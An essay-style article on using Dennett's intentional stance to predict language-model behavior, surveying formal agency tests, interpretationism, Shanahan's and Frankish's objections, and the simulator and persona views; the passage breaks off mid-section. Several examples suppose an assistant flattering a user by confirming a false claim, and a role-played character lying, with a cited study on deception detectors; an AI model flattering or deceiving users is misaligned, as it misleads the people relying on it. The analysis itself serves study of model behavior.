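# The Intentional Stance as a Predictive Tool for Language-Model Behavior

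## Three ways to predict a system, and what a language model is

The intentional stance is a strategy for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the strategy and defended it for decades. People constantly apply it to one another, mostly without noticing, and they also apply it to animals, chess programs, and now large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A programmer who says that the assistant "thinks the test is broken" and "wants to delete it" is predicting what it will do next, whatever else the remark may mean. The programmer could also make that prediction from the statistics of text or from the arithmetic inside the network. It is an empirical question whether attributing beliefs and desires predicts behavior better than those methods,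 and where it misleads. Answering it requires some knowledge of Dennett's theory and of how the models work.

### The three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways a chess player might predict a computer opponent's next move. From the physical stance, the player uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace energy through the circuits until the machine produces a move. From the design stance, the player ignores the material and relies on what each part is for. A player who has the program can follow its instructions, assuming that every component does its job. From the intentional stance, the player also assumes that the design is good, and works out the most rational move given the goals of chess, the rules, and the machine's information about the board.

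Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and from there to the intentional stance, saves labor but adds a way of being wrong each time. A design-stance prediction fails when a part breaks, and the player would need physics to predict what a flooded computer will do. An intentional prediction fails then too, and also when the program plays poorly and misses the best move. Dennett nevertheless thought the intentional stance was the only workable method against the best programs of 1971, which had become too complex for their designers to follow. It seldom identifies a single move, but it rules out most of them, since perhaps half a dozen legal moves in a typical position are worth considering.

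Dennett (1981) set out the method in steps in *True Believers*. The forecaster first decides to treat the system as rational, then works out what it ought to believe, and then what it ought to desire, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, the forecaster predicts that the system will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

An intentional-stance prediction depends mostly on what the system ought to believe and desire. Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to ascribe all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. Ascribing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as a lie from a trusted friend. For desires, the forecaster starts with basic ones (in people, survival, food and comfort) and adds whatever the system would consider a means to them. The forecaster first assumes ideal rationality,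 then lowers that estimate as errors appear. Dennett also cautions that words let people express very specific desires, such as for a two-egg mushroom omelet, but force a precision on beliefs and desires that these may not have had before. The caution matters for language models, whose entire behavior may consist of words.

A thermostat is the case where the intentional stance earns least. One can say that it believes the room is too cold, wants it warmer, and will therefore switch on the boiler. One can also say that it switches on the boiler whenever the temperature falls below the setting. The predictions are identical and the second takes no more effort. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, meaning a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, meaning something that chooses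 outputs to maximize some goal. If *M_d* is the probability that the device descriptions taken together give to the observed behavior, and *M_g* the probability that the agent descriptions give to it, then with equal odds at the outset

*P*(agent | behavior) = *M_g* / (*M_g* + *M_d*).

If the agent descriptions gave the observed moves a probability of 0.02 and the device descriptions gave them 0.005, the result would be a probability of 0.8 that the system is an agent. In one version of the scheme, each extra bit of length halves a device description's initial weight, so a long list of rules has to predict much better than a short one to end up with more weight.

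The test case is a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device description of the triangle is a table of 24 entries, one for each combination of its last move and the object ahead. An agent description consists only of a target balloon and the assumption that the triangle takes the best route to it, with occasional mistakes. Which kind of description fits better depends on the trajectory.

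On this measure the thermostat is a borderline case, but the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is not. It too is purely reactive, taking in a board position and producing a move without searching future positions. But a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while its goal, winning at Go, fits in one line. Orseau and colleagues conclude that an entirely reactive system can be a strong candidate for the intentional stance. However, the short description leaves the forecaster to work out which moves serve the goal, which a poor Go player cannot do. Dennett had already noted this problem for chess.

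### Real patterns

The intentional stance is a shortcut, which raises the question of whether the beliefs it attributes are real or merely convenient. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) addresses this question with a test borrowed from information theory. Dennett printed six frames of 900 dots each, all produced by a rule that alternates ten black dots with ten white dots to make five black bars. He then added different amounts of random noise to the frames, from a little to so much that no bars were visible.

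One way to send a frame to someone else is to list every dot, which takes 900 bits and works for any frame. Another is to send the rule plus a list of exceptions, which is far shorter when there are few exceptions. If a quarter of the dots are exceptions, even the most efficient list of them takes roughly 730 bits, so the saving is small. If half are exceptions, there is no saving. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

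The criterion allows for error and for several patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses the simple bar rule and expects many mistakes. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to calculate much more. Brown may say that Jones's pattern is only an appearance. Jones can reply that he is getting just as rich, since the simple rule lets him place more bets. The better method depends on how much money the bettor would lose on mistakes and how much calculation he can do.

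Dennett's most extreme illustration uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each tick according to one fixed rule about their neighbors. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid's next state exactly. In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer out of such cells and have it play chess, though one such construction would need on the order of ten trillion cells. An observer who realizes that the grid is playing chess can predict what it will do by computing trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by working out White's best move. The second method can fail if the chess program is weak or stray debris wrecks the machine. Dennett ranks physical predictions as more accurate than design predictions, and design predictions as more accurate than intentional ones, but the more accurate methods usually require an impractical amount of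 computation. So attributing beliefs to a system can be worthwhile even when a more accurate description exists.

### What is up to the observer

The choice of stance depends on the person's purpose and on how much they know about the system. Dennett assigned the intentional stance to the computer's opponent, the design stance to the person redesigning it and the physical stance to the person repairing it, and saw no inconsistency in one person switching among the three. Someone who doesn't know how a thermostat is wired may find it useful to attribute beliefs to it, while an engineer who understands it doesn't need to.

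Dennett holds that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective". He takes up a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians know physics so well that they can predict human beings particle by particle, without mentioning beliefs. They can foresee the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. But they miss something if they fail to see that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. That regularity exists whether or not the Martians use it.

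*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment, assumes that one can generally interpret a system as an agent in many different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness is an objective measure. In their view, a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits the system, and the model already reflects the analyst's choices. One choice is how finely to specify the goal, for example as winning a tennis match or as winning it in under a certain number of minutes.

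Dennett could accept much of this. He allowed that two interpretations of one person might both predict well over the long run and still disagree about crucial cases, with no deeper fact to decide between them. A forecaster needs only an attribution that fits the behavior. Once someone has fixed the attribution, the behavior to be predicted and the scoring method, the number of correct predictions doesn't depend on who is observing. But the observer chooses all three, and an observer who chooses them after seeing the behavior can make nearly any attribution fit.

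Dennett held that having beliefs just means being reliably predictable through the intentional stance, but one can use the stance without accepting that view. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a pragmatic device and warns against taking sophisticated behavior as evidence that a model really has intentionality. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that the shortcut is harmless with a thermostat but risky in practice with a language model, whose output is fluent enough to keep people attributing beliefs to it long after doing so has stopped being useful.

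### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other tokens smaller values. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and appends it to the input. If it draws "all", the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps until the reply is complete.

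Because of the random draw, the same question can produce different replies. Forecasting a language model well therefore often means predicting how frequently it will give each kind of answer.

The probabilities come from the network's parameters, or weights, which can number in the hundreds of billions or more. Training adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting the next token across trillions of tokens of text. This first stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It will answer a question to the extent that answers usually follow questions in its training data. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin list three parts: instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with suitable responses; preference alignment, which pushes the model toward responses that people rate more highly; and reinforcement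 learning for reasoning, which rewards the model for solving problems.

A network's context is everything it receives as input when it computes the next token. In a chat, the context normally begins with a system prompt, which the developer silently adds before the user's words to define the assistant's role and tone. Jurafsky and Martin give a minimal example prompt instructing the assistant to be helpful and knowledgeable and to answer concisely and correctly. The user's message comes next, followed by the model's own output, which is added token by token. The weights stay the same throughout the conversation, so anything the model appears to learn from the user is held in the context. Thousands of conversations can run on the same weights at once, each as a separate instance with its own context.

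Many current models also write out intermediate steps before the final answer. This written reasoning is output like any other, and each token is added to the context and changes the probabilities of later tokens. A forecaster who can read the reasoning has more information for predicting the answer than one who sees only the question.

Dennett's three stances do not fit a language model neatly. Engineers wrote the training procedure, but nobody planned a function for each weight, so someone taking the design stance has less to go on than with an ordinary program. Two other kinds of description take its place. Mechanistic descriptions base predictions on the computations inside the network. Statistical descriptions base them on regularities in training text, prompts and past outputs, without appealing to beliefs or desires. Dennett described a method for predicting people that resembles the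 statistical one. When every intentional prediction of a person's conduct fails, others may fall back on the record of that person's past responses. He counted this as a kind of design stance.

### One reply, predicted three ways

Suppose an assistant has the minimal system prompt from the textbook, and a user who is writing a pub quiz tells it, "The capital of Australia is Sydney. Please confirm." Will the assistant confirm?

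The statistical forecaster looks for similar text. Requests for confirmation are often followed by a yes, which favors agreement. But many texts correct the mistake of calling Sydney the capital of Australia, and the forecaster may find from a log of the assistant's earlier replies that it usually corrects well-known errors. The forecaster therefore predicts a correction naming Canberra, and may even be able to predict the opening words from the log. This method needs a large body of relevant text, ideally including the assistant's own past outputs. It is much less useful for an obscure falsehood that no one has corrected in print, where it might well predict a yes.

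A mechanistic forecaster needs the weights. The simplest method is to run the network on the prompt and read off the probabilities, which gives the right answer but, like the list of 900 dots, explains little. A shorter description must identify the internal activity that links Australia to Canberra and the activity that carries the user's assertion forward, then measure how much each contributes to the first words of the reply. This requires access to the internals, tools for interpreting them, and some reason to think that the same parts have the same function on other prompts.

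The intentional forecaster follows Dennett's method. The training text contained the truth about Canberra many times, so the assistant ought to believe it. From the context, it ought also to believe that the user is mistaken and is about to put the mistake into a quiz. Post-training and the system prompt suggest a desire to give correct and helpful answers. A rational agent with those beliefs and that desire would correct the user, probably politely. To predict this, the forecaster needs only the text of the conversation and a rough idea of the training, not the weights or a log of similar exchanges, but can predict little about the wording of the correction.

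The weak point of this prediction is the desire it ascribes to the assistant. If post-training rewarded replies that users liked, a forecaster could equally ascribe a desire to please, and then the assistant might agree with the user instead. The forecaster needs evidence from other conversations to choose between the two desires, and must choose before seeing the reply for the result to count as a prediction.

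Attributing beliefs and desires to the assistant becomes useful when the request changes. If the user instead asks for a line of dialogue in which an overconfident tour guide tells visitors that Sydney is the capital, the same belief about Canberra and the same desire to help predict that the assistant will write the false sentence. A count of replies to requests for confirmation would not lead a statistical forecaster to expect this, so the forecaster would need a different set of examples.

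But a language model's context can also change what the forecaster should ascribe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's criterion for models, on which a system has a belief to the extent that ascribing it predicts the system's behavior. It adds that changing the context easily changes such beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If the system prompt had cast the assistant as a quiz host who gets everything wrong, a confident "Yes, Sydney" would be the more likely reply. The forecaster could predict this reply by ascribing the false belief to the host, a persona that the text expresses, while still ascribing the true one to the model.

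## When an attribution of belief or desire is more than a redescription

Any behavior fits some desire. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible action a number for how much a system wants it. Given a record of what a system did in a hundred situations, we can write a utility function that assigns 1 to the action it took in each situation and 0 to every other action. According to this function, the system did what it most wanted every time. The same method works equally well for a chess champion, a stone and a random-number generator.

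A utility function that is filled in for each situation only after the system has acted in it can't predict what the system will do next. Orseau and colleagues accept that one can describe any physical system either as an agent or as a device. Being able to describe a system as an agent therefore doesn't, by itself, help anyone predict its behavior.

Redescription is harder to spot in everyday cases. Suppose an assistant corrects one user's mistake about the capital of Australia but goes along with another user's. A forecaster who explains that the assistant wanted to be accurate in the first conversation and to please the user in the second has only redescribed the two replies.

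An attribution of belief or desire does more than redescribe behavior when the forecaster accepts some restrictions on it. The forecaster should attribute few attitudes relative to the behavior they cover, so that one desire has to account for many replies. These attitudes should stay the same across situations unless something observable, such as a new instruction, changes them. They should predict cases that the forecaster did not use in choosing them. They should also predict better than a rival description named in advance, such as "the assistant agrees with whatever the user asserts". Attributing a desire for warmth to a thermostat fails only this last requirement.

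A short attribution can still be a mere redescription. "It wants to respond appropriately" is short and never changes, but it fits any reply the forecaster is willing to call appropriate.

### A worked example in bits

One way to quantify these restrictions is to measure the length of a description. Suppose a researcher shows a model every possible pair of ten outcomes, 45 pairs in all, and asks which outcome in each pair it prefers. The simplest record of the answers is a lookup table with one bit, a 0 or 1, for each pair, so it takes 45 bits.

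A ranking of the ten outcomes might do the job in less space, if the model usually picks the higher-ranked one. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings, so specifying one takes log2(10!), or about 21.8 bits. The description must also say which answers go against the ranking. If a fraction *p* of them do, the corrections cost about

45 × [*p* log2(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log2(1/(1 − *p*))] bits.

| Answers against the ranking | Ranking | Corrections | Total | Lookup table |
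|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.8 | 12.9 | 34.7 | 45 |
| 11.5% | 21.8 | 23.2 | 45.0 | 45 |
| 20% | 21.8 | 32.5 | 54.3 | 45 |

The ranking is a shorter description than the table at a 5% error rate, but a longer one at 20%, even though it still predicts four answers in five correctly. A forecaster who can choose among 3.6 million rankings after seeing the answers will find one that fits well over half of them, even if the model answered at random. The description must therefore include the 21.8 bits needed to specify the chosen ranking. A forecaster who fixed the ranking beforehand, perhaps from an earlier experiment, would not have to count those bits.

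Larger sets of outcomes favor the ranking. A hundred outcomes make 4,950 pairs, but a ranking of them takes only about 525 bits, so it can be wrong about 31% of the pairs before the ranking and its corrections take as many bits as the table. The bit totals also leave out the ranking's ability to predict untested pairs. If the researcher has asked about only 30 of the original 45 pairs, a ranking fitted to those 30 predicts the other 15, which the table leaves blank.

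The table is easy to improve on, though, and a rule such as "pick the first option" is a harder comparison because it takes almost no space to state. If the researcher always lists each pair in alphabetical order, the choices of a model that follows this rule will perfectly fit a preference ranking from A to J. Even if the model followed the rule only 90% of the time, the rule and its corrections would take about 21 bits, slightly less than the ranking before any corrections. The researcher can tell the two apart by asking about each pair in both orders, since a preference predicts the same choice both times and the position rule predicts that the choice will change.

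### Formal tests of agency

Orseau and colleagues do this kind of accounting for their triangle moving among four balloons. For each possible target, a program works out the best moves from every cell and then gives the observed path a probability that depends on how many of its moves were best ones. It averages over the four targets and over possible error rates, so nobody can choose the most flattering goal afterwards for free. The device description is likewise an average, over the ways of filling in the table of reactions. A path to which a description gives probability *P* costs log2(1/*P*) bits. Converted to bits, the results include these:

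| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Toward one balloon, then another (goal fixed) | 93.0 | 132.9 |
| The same path (goal may switch) | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

Each bit of difference doubles the odds, so the straight path favors the agent description by more than 900 to 1. The clumsy path also favors it, because a system following a table of reactions would have trouble reaching that balloon at all, so attributing a desire can evidently be justified even when the system pursues it quite incompetently.

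The path with two targets shows how goal stability affects fit. An agent with one fixed goal fits this path worse than the device does, while an agent that may change its goal fits it far better than either. The calculation gives a switch at step *t* a probability of 1/(*t* + 1), so one switch lowers the fit by a few bits and a switch at every step would lower it by many more.

The random path shows a limit of the method, which picks the better of two descriptions even when both predict poorly. The method assigns the device description a probability of 0.92, but a forecaster who gave all four directions equal chances at every step would have needed 200 bits for the path, fewer than either description.

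*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a different test. It defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. The analyst starts with a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which, and adds "mechanism" variables that set how each one responds to its causes. The analyst then changes the mechanism linking an action to its result and checks whether the policy changes in response. For example, a mouse that turns left to reach cheese will learn to turn right if someone rearranges the maze to put the cheese on the right. A ball that rolls left down a slope is not an agent under this definition, because it would keep rolling left whatever was at the bottom.

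Suppose an assistant always delivers finished files by calling a command named "submit", but its instructions now say that "submit" deletes the file. If we attribute to it a desire to deliver the file, we can predict that it will look for another command, whereas if we attribute only a habit of ending tasks with "submit", we can predict that it won't. A utility function that assigns a 1 to whatever the system did gives us no prediction. It also matters whether a researcher describes the change in the context, as in this example, or retrains the network under it. If the model's policy changes only after retraining, that shows that the training process responds to consequences, which is little help in predicting what the current model will do.

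*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds on this approach but criticizes it for not defining what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and in the mouse example the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two drawings. The paper also objects that the approach assumes some variables represent agents' utilities and is too theoretical to apply in practice.

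*Measuring Goal-Directedness* scores a goal by how much it helps to predict the system's choices. The analyst builds a model that favors options that serve the goal better, and adjusts how strongly it favors them to fit the behavior as well as possible. The score is how much better this model predicts the choices than treating all options as equally likely. Suppose a mouse repeatedly chooses between two corridors, one of which has cheese in it. If it always takes the one with the cheese, the score for the goal of getting cheese is one bit per choice. If it does so 90% of the time, the score is 0.53 bits, and at 50% it is zero.

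Chance is a weak baseline, however. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always turns left out of habit also scores the full bit. To distinguish the habit from a desire for cheese, the analyst has to move the cheese, as in Kenton and colleagues' test, or score a device description alongside the goal, as Orseau and colleagues do.

### Interpretationism

According to interpretationism, a family of views that includes Dennett's, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behavior well. On this view, there is no further question about whether a system that passes every one of these tests really has beliefs, even if people could still argue about it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say that to explain behavior well, roughly, a hypothesis must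 be sufficiently simpler than the alternatives, and its predictions must be accurate enough over a wide enough range of circumstances, including hypothetical ones.

Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is about as simple as explaining the fall by gravity, but it gives worse predictions once circumstances vary. Explaining someone's coffee purchase in terms of their cells is much more complicated than saying that they wanted a coffee, without enough extra accuracy to make up for it. So the coffee drinker, unlike the apple, has desires.

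Lederman and Mahowald rely on cases in which a language model invents a name. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The description fits Robespierre. Attributing to the model an intention to use the name for Robespierre would explain the whole passage and also predict the model's answers to further questions about Marion Starlight.

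Lederman and Mahowald contrast attributing beliefs and desires to a language model with the view that it is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written. They defend this view for most new sentences, which can inherit their meaning from the text the model learned from. But when a model invents a name for Robespierre, the name can't inherit its reference this way, because presumably nobody had used it for him before. A better rival to attributing intentions is to expect the model to continue a biography of Robespierre consistently under a changed name, which would predict the same further answers. The example shows that an attribution can be compact and yield new predictions, but not that it is better than this description, and Lederman and Mahowald say that it would take much more work to establish how reliably models use invented names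 this way.

Other philosophers disagree about whether such attributions are literally true. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models cannot plausibly have the intentions that would give their words literal meaning. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. They could all make the same forecast about Marion Starlight. Their disagreement affects prediction only where it leads someone to expect different behavior.

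### Shanahan's objection

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) does not object to saying that a phone thinks its owner is in the car park. He treats this use of the intentional stance as harmless shorthand. With language models, he thinks people may forget that it is shorthand.

Shanahan's argument depends on separating the bare model from the system around it. Someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking the bare model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text, even though they seem to be asking about the Moon. The bare model does the same thing with "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", although the first answer is a fact about the world and the second a fact about a novel. Shanahan distinguishes knowing which word tends to follow a phrase about Rwanda's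 southern neighbor from knowing which country that neighbor is. If the two were the same, a person who knows that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would know that "twinkle twinkle little", which makes no sense.

Shanahan argues differently about the whole system, comparing Bob, who tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda, with a simple question-answering program that gives her the same answer. Bob knows that Alice is asking and what she wants to find out. He can also change his mind after looking at a map, asking someone else, or arguing the point. The program can do none of this, and Shanahan holds that nothing counts as a belief about the shared world unless its holder can update it on evidence from that world.

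Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, thinks the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as a system gains abilities. He denies having meant, as some readers thought, that a system which predicts tokens cannot have beliefs. A simple chatbot cannot go and see whether a pot is full of water. Adding vision, web access, the ability to run code and finally a body brings the system closer to the creatures for which people developed the word.

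A forecaster who attributes a belief to a language model can predict too much from it. "Bob believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda" supports predictions about what Bob will say, where he will travel and what he will do if a map contradicts him. The same attribution to a text-only program supports only the predictions about conversation. Attributing beliefs may still be the best way to predict that conversation, even though the bare model only predicts tokens. Similarly, in Dennett's example of a chess game played in the Game of Life, knowing the rule for switching cells does not settle how best to predict the moves. A modern assistant that answers "the Shire" to a question about a novel will usually also tell a user who wants to fly there that it is fictional. Attributing two beliefs to the assistant, one about the novel and one about the world, helps to predict this.

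Shanahan also offers a better statistical alternative to the intentional stance than "likely text". He suggests that a model post-trained on human ratings is in effect being asked which likely words users and raters would most approve of. Given a prompt about a divisive politician, an untuned model might offer praise or a crude insult, while one tuned by raters who favor neutrality might say "a well-known politician". This account of the model mentions no beliefs or desires. But to apply it to a factual question, a forecaster has to work out what is true and what the user wants to know, which is most of what the intentional stance requires.

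### Frankish's single desire

In *What are large language models doing?*, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2024) tries to be as generous to the models as possible but still allows them only one basic desire. He adopts two rules from Dennett: we should take the intentional stance only where it gives predictions that are not feasible otherwise, and we should ascribe no more specific a belief or desire than those predictions require. A thermostat, for example, cannot tell rooms, temperatures or boilers from other things, so we should ascribe to it at most the belief that "the something is too something".

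Frankish grants the models many beliefs. In an informal test, ChatGPT 3.5 told him that the novelist Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then answered that Balzac was not in Rome that day, that the bride was also in Berdychiv, and that an admirer who wanted to visit the place of the wedding should go there. Frankish thinks that only someone who ascribed the belief about Berdychiv could have predicted these replies. But the town's name was already in the context, so a simpler rule, "stay consistent with the place already mentioned", would also predict the later replies. Asking the questions in fresh conversations would separate the two explanations, and later experiments on belief make this sort of check systematic. In one of Frankish's other trials, the model said that the wedding took place in Paris.

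Frankish is stricter about desires. On Dennett's method, a system ought to desire what it needs, but informing or warning people serves no need of a language model. Yet the intentional stance works only if something motivates the model's replies. Frankish compares the model to a chess computer, which gets neither money nor enjoyment from a game, so the most economical attribution is that it wants to play chess. Similarly, he suggests, a language model wants to play the "chat game", in which the player receives text and must reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation. The reply must be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, unless an instruction changes the rules for a session, for example by asking for fiction or verse.

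Frankish argues that describing the model as wanting to predict the next word would offer no real advantage over the design stance, because the forecaster would have to ascribe detailed beliefs about word sequences in each context. Describing it as playing the chat game is more useful, because a belief such as "Balzac married in Berdychiv" bears on many questions.

The proposal meets the demand for few and stable attitudes, but it is less clear what it rules out. Frankish allows that models often break the rule about truthfulness, and that instructions can change the other rules. If every odd reply can be treated as a bad move or a change of rules, the chat game fits any behavior. The proposal does better if the rules are fixed in advance, though it then gets some cases wrong. For example, many assistants refuse clear, answerable requests for dangerous information. A cooperative conversationalist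 would answer, but adding a desire to avoid harm predicts the refusal. The chat game also doesn't distinguish an assistant that corrects mistaken users from one that flatters them, a difference that may matter most to a forecaster.

Frankish explains why we should attribute a richer set of desires to people than to chatbots. A desire to play the chat game might be enough to explain what people write, but their words are part of a much larger pattern of action. By that reasoning, the case for attributing a single desire to models weakens as they begin to act. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes coding agents that split a task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. It is natural to predict such a system's behavior from beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification, and an intention to carry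 out its current plan.

They also raise three doubts about these attributions. The user sets the goal, most agents start each session with no memory of the last, and training and prompts may leave a patchwork of competing tendencies instead of a set of desires. The first doubt matters less for prediction than for whether the desires are genuine, because a forecaster can write down a goal stated in the prompt before the agent acts. A patchwork would be a more serious problem for prediction, since it would make the agent depart from that goal in ways the attribution doesn't predict.

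Evidence from games is weaker than it may appear. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. ChatGPT-3 offered more as proposer if it had earlier played the responder, while ChatGPT-4's offer stayed the same. ChatGPT-4 asked for less as responder if it had earlier played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can use game theory with other agents. But the results would also fit a description of each model as a device whose offers and demands shift with the earlier roles and numbers in its context, and the shifts differ between the two models. A forecaster can't determine from these results which description would better predict play in a new game.

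### When small changes in wording change the behavior

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to belief-desire explanations of language models. If a slight change to a question produces very different behavior, it is hard to argue that the model is pursuing one goal by various means. They sketch two replies.

One reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied answers, and that the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. This keeps the number of desires small but makes the beliefs harder to check. If a forecaster can call any awkward answer a lie, no evidence can count against an attribution. The forecaster therefore needs an independent way to find out what the model believes, perhaps from its internals, or must at least say in advance when it will lie.

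The other reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. A model that writes poetry in one conversation and plays chess in another is then two agents, and the second wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. In the coding example, this requires a new ranking of 21.8 bits for every conversation, and we can't forecast the answers in a new conversation until some have come in. Both problems largely disappear when the opening text reveals the goal, as a request for a game of chess does. They remain when the wording of a prompt changes the model's choices in a direction nobody could have predicted.

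## Which entity the attributions describe: the model, the conversation or the character

If every conversation produces a separate agent, then a sentence such as "the model wants to win at chess" has the wrong subject. The choice of subject changes what the sentence predicts. Suppose a novelist asks an assistant to role-play Dr. Moray, a chemist who plans to poison a city's reservoir, while the novelist plays a detective. When the detective asks where Moray was last night, the reply is a lie. A forecaster who explains the lie by a desire to poison the reservoir can attribute that desire to the character, to this conversation's instance of the model, or to the model as a whole.

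All three attributions predict more lies as long as the scene lasts. They differ once the context changes.

| Change in the context | Moray wants to poison the reservoir | This instance wants to | The model wants to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detective produces a witness | Another lie | Another lie | Another lie |
| The novelist ends the scene and asks how cities protect their water | No prediction | Harmful advice | Harmful advice |
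| A stranger asks the same question in a new conversation | No prediction | No prediction | Harmful advice |

An ordinary assistant would probably give sound advice in both of the last two cases. That counts against attributing the desire to the instance or the model, but attributing it to Moray doesn't predict the sound advice. To predict it in the novelist's conversation, the forecaster has to add that the instance wants to help the novelist. Wanting to help also explains why the instance plays Moray and why it stops when told to.

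### Models as simulators

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, made the idea that a language model plays characters influential. According to the summary in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a base model is an engine that can generate a vast range of characters, or simulacra, to suit the context. One prompt might produce a knowledgeable physician and another a Shakespearean villain. On this view, it makes much more sense to ask what the physician believes than what the engine believes.

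Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, reached a similar view by considering where training text comes from. People's beliefs and goals shape what they write, so a network can predict the next word better if it can infer what sort of person is writing. Andreas claims that language models, while predicting words, sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of the people it mentions. Andreas also claims that these representations then influence the text a model generates, much as a person's intentions influence what they say.

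Andreas illustrated both claims with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions that the author believes. He trained a small language model on 10,000 articles, with no information about who wrote which. Of the articles the model generated, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second, and 36% only with the third. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the model's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. When he set the model's starting state to the average for the first type, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

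Someone who identified the author type from the first few lines of an article could predict much of the rest. Predicting from the beliefs of the network as a whole would fail, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next. Andreas concludes that when a model has learned from people who disagree, we should not expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any particular proposition.

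The encyclopedia is much tidier than the internet, though, and the language models of 2022 often failed to write consistently as one author. In one sample from GPT-3, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that she always made it for them when they were a child. A reader could not have predicted that passage by attributing a coherent set of beliefs to its author.

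Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds applied the role-play idea to chat assistants in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) restates the simulator view, describing the model as generating "a set of simulacra in superposition". Before the novelist's scene begins, the instructions fit both a theatrical Moray and a cold, precise one. Each sampled word makes some versions more likely than others, and if the novelist regenerates the opening reply, a different Moray may appear. A forecaster should therefore spread early predictions over several characters and narrow them as the scene goes on.

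*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) uses the example of a villain to argue against attributing beliefs to language models. If a single prompt can invert what a model seems to believe, the essay says, then talk of its beliefs has limited use, and it is better to describe the model as a system that predicts and steers. This is a reasonable objection to attributing the beliefs to the model, but a weaker objection to attributing them to the character, as with the quiz host whose wrong answers could be predicted from the system prompt.

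### The persona selection model

The simulator view gives no character special status, but *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives it to the Assistant, the character whose side of the dialogue a chat model writes. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and present their account as a refinement of earlier ideas, including those of janus and Andreas. In pre-training, the stage that produces a base model, the network learns to simulate real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant.

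The formal statement of *The persona selection model* treats each post-training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, personas that would be likely to give that reply gain weight and the others lose it. In symbols, with ∝ meaning "is proportional to",

*P*(persona | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(persona) × *P*(*y* | *x*, persona).

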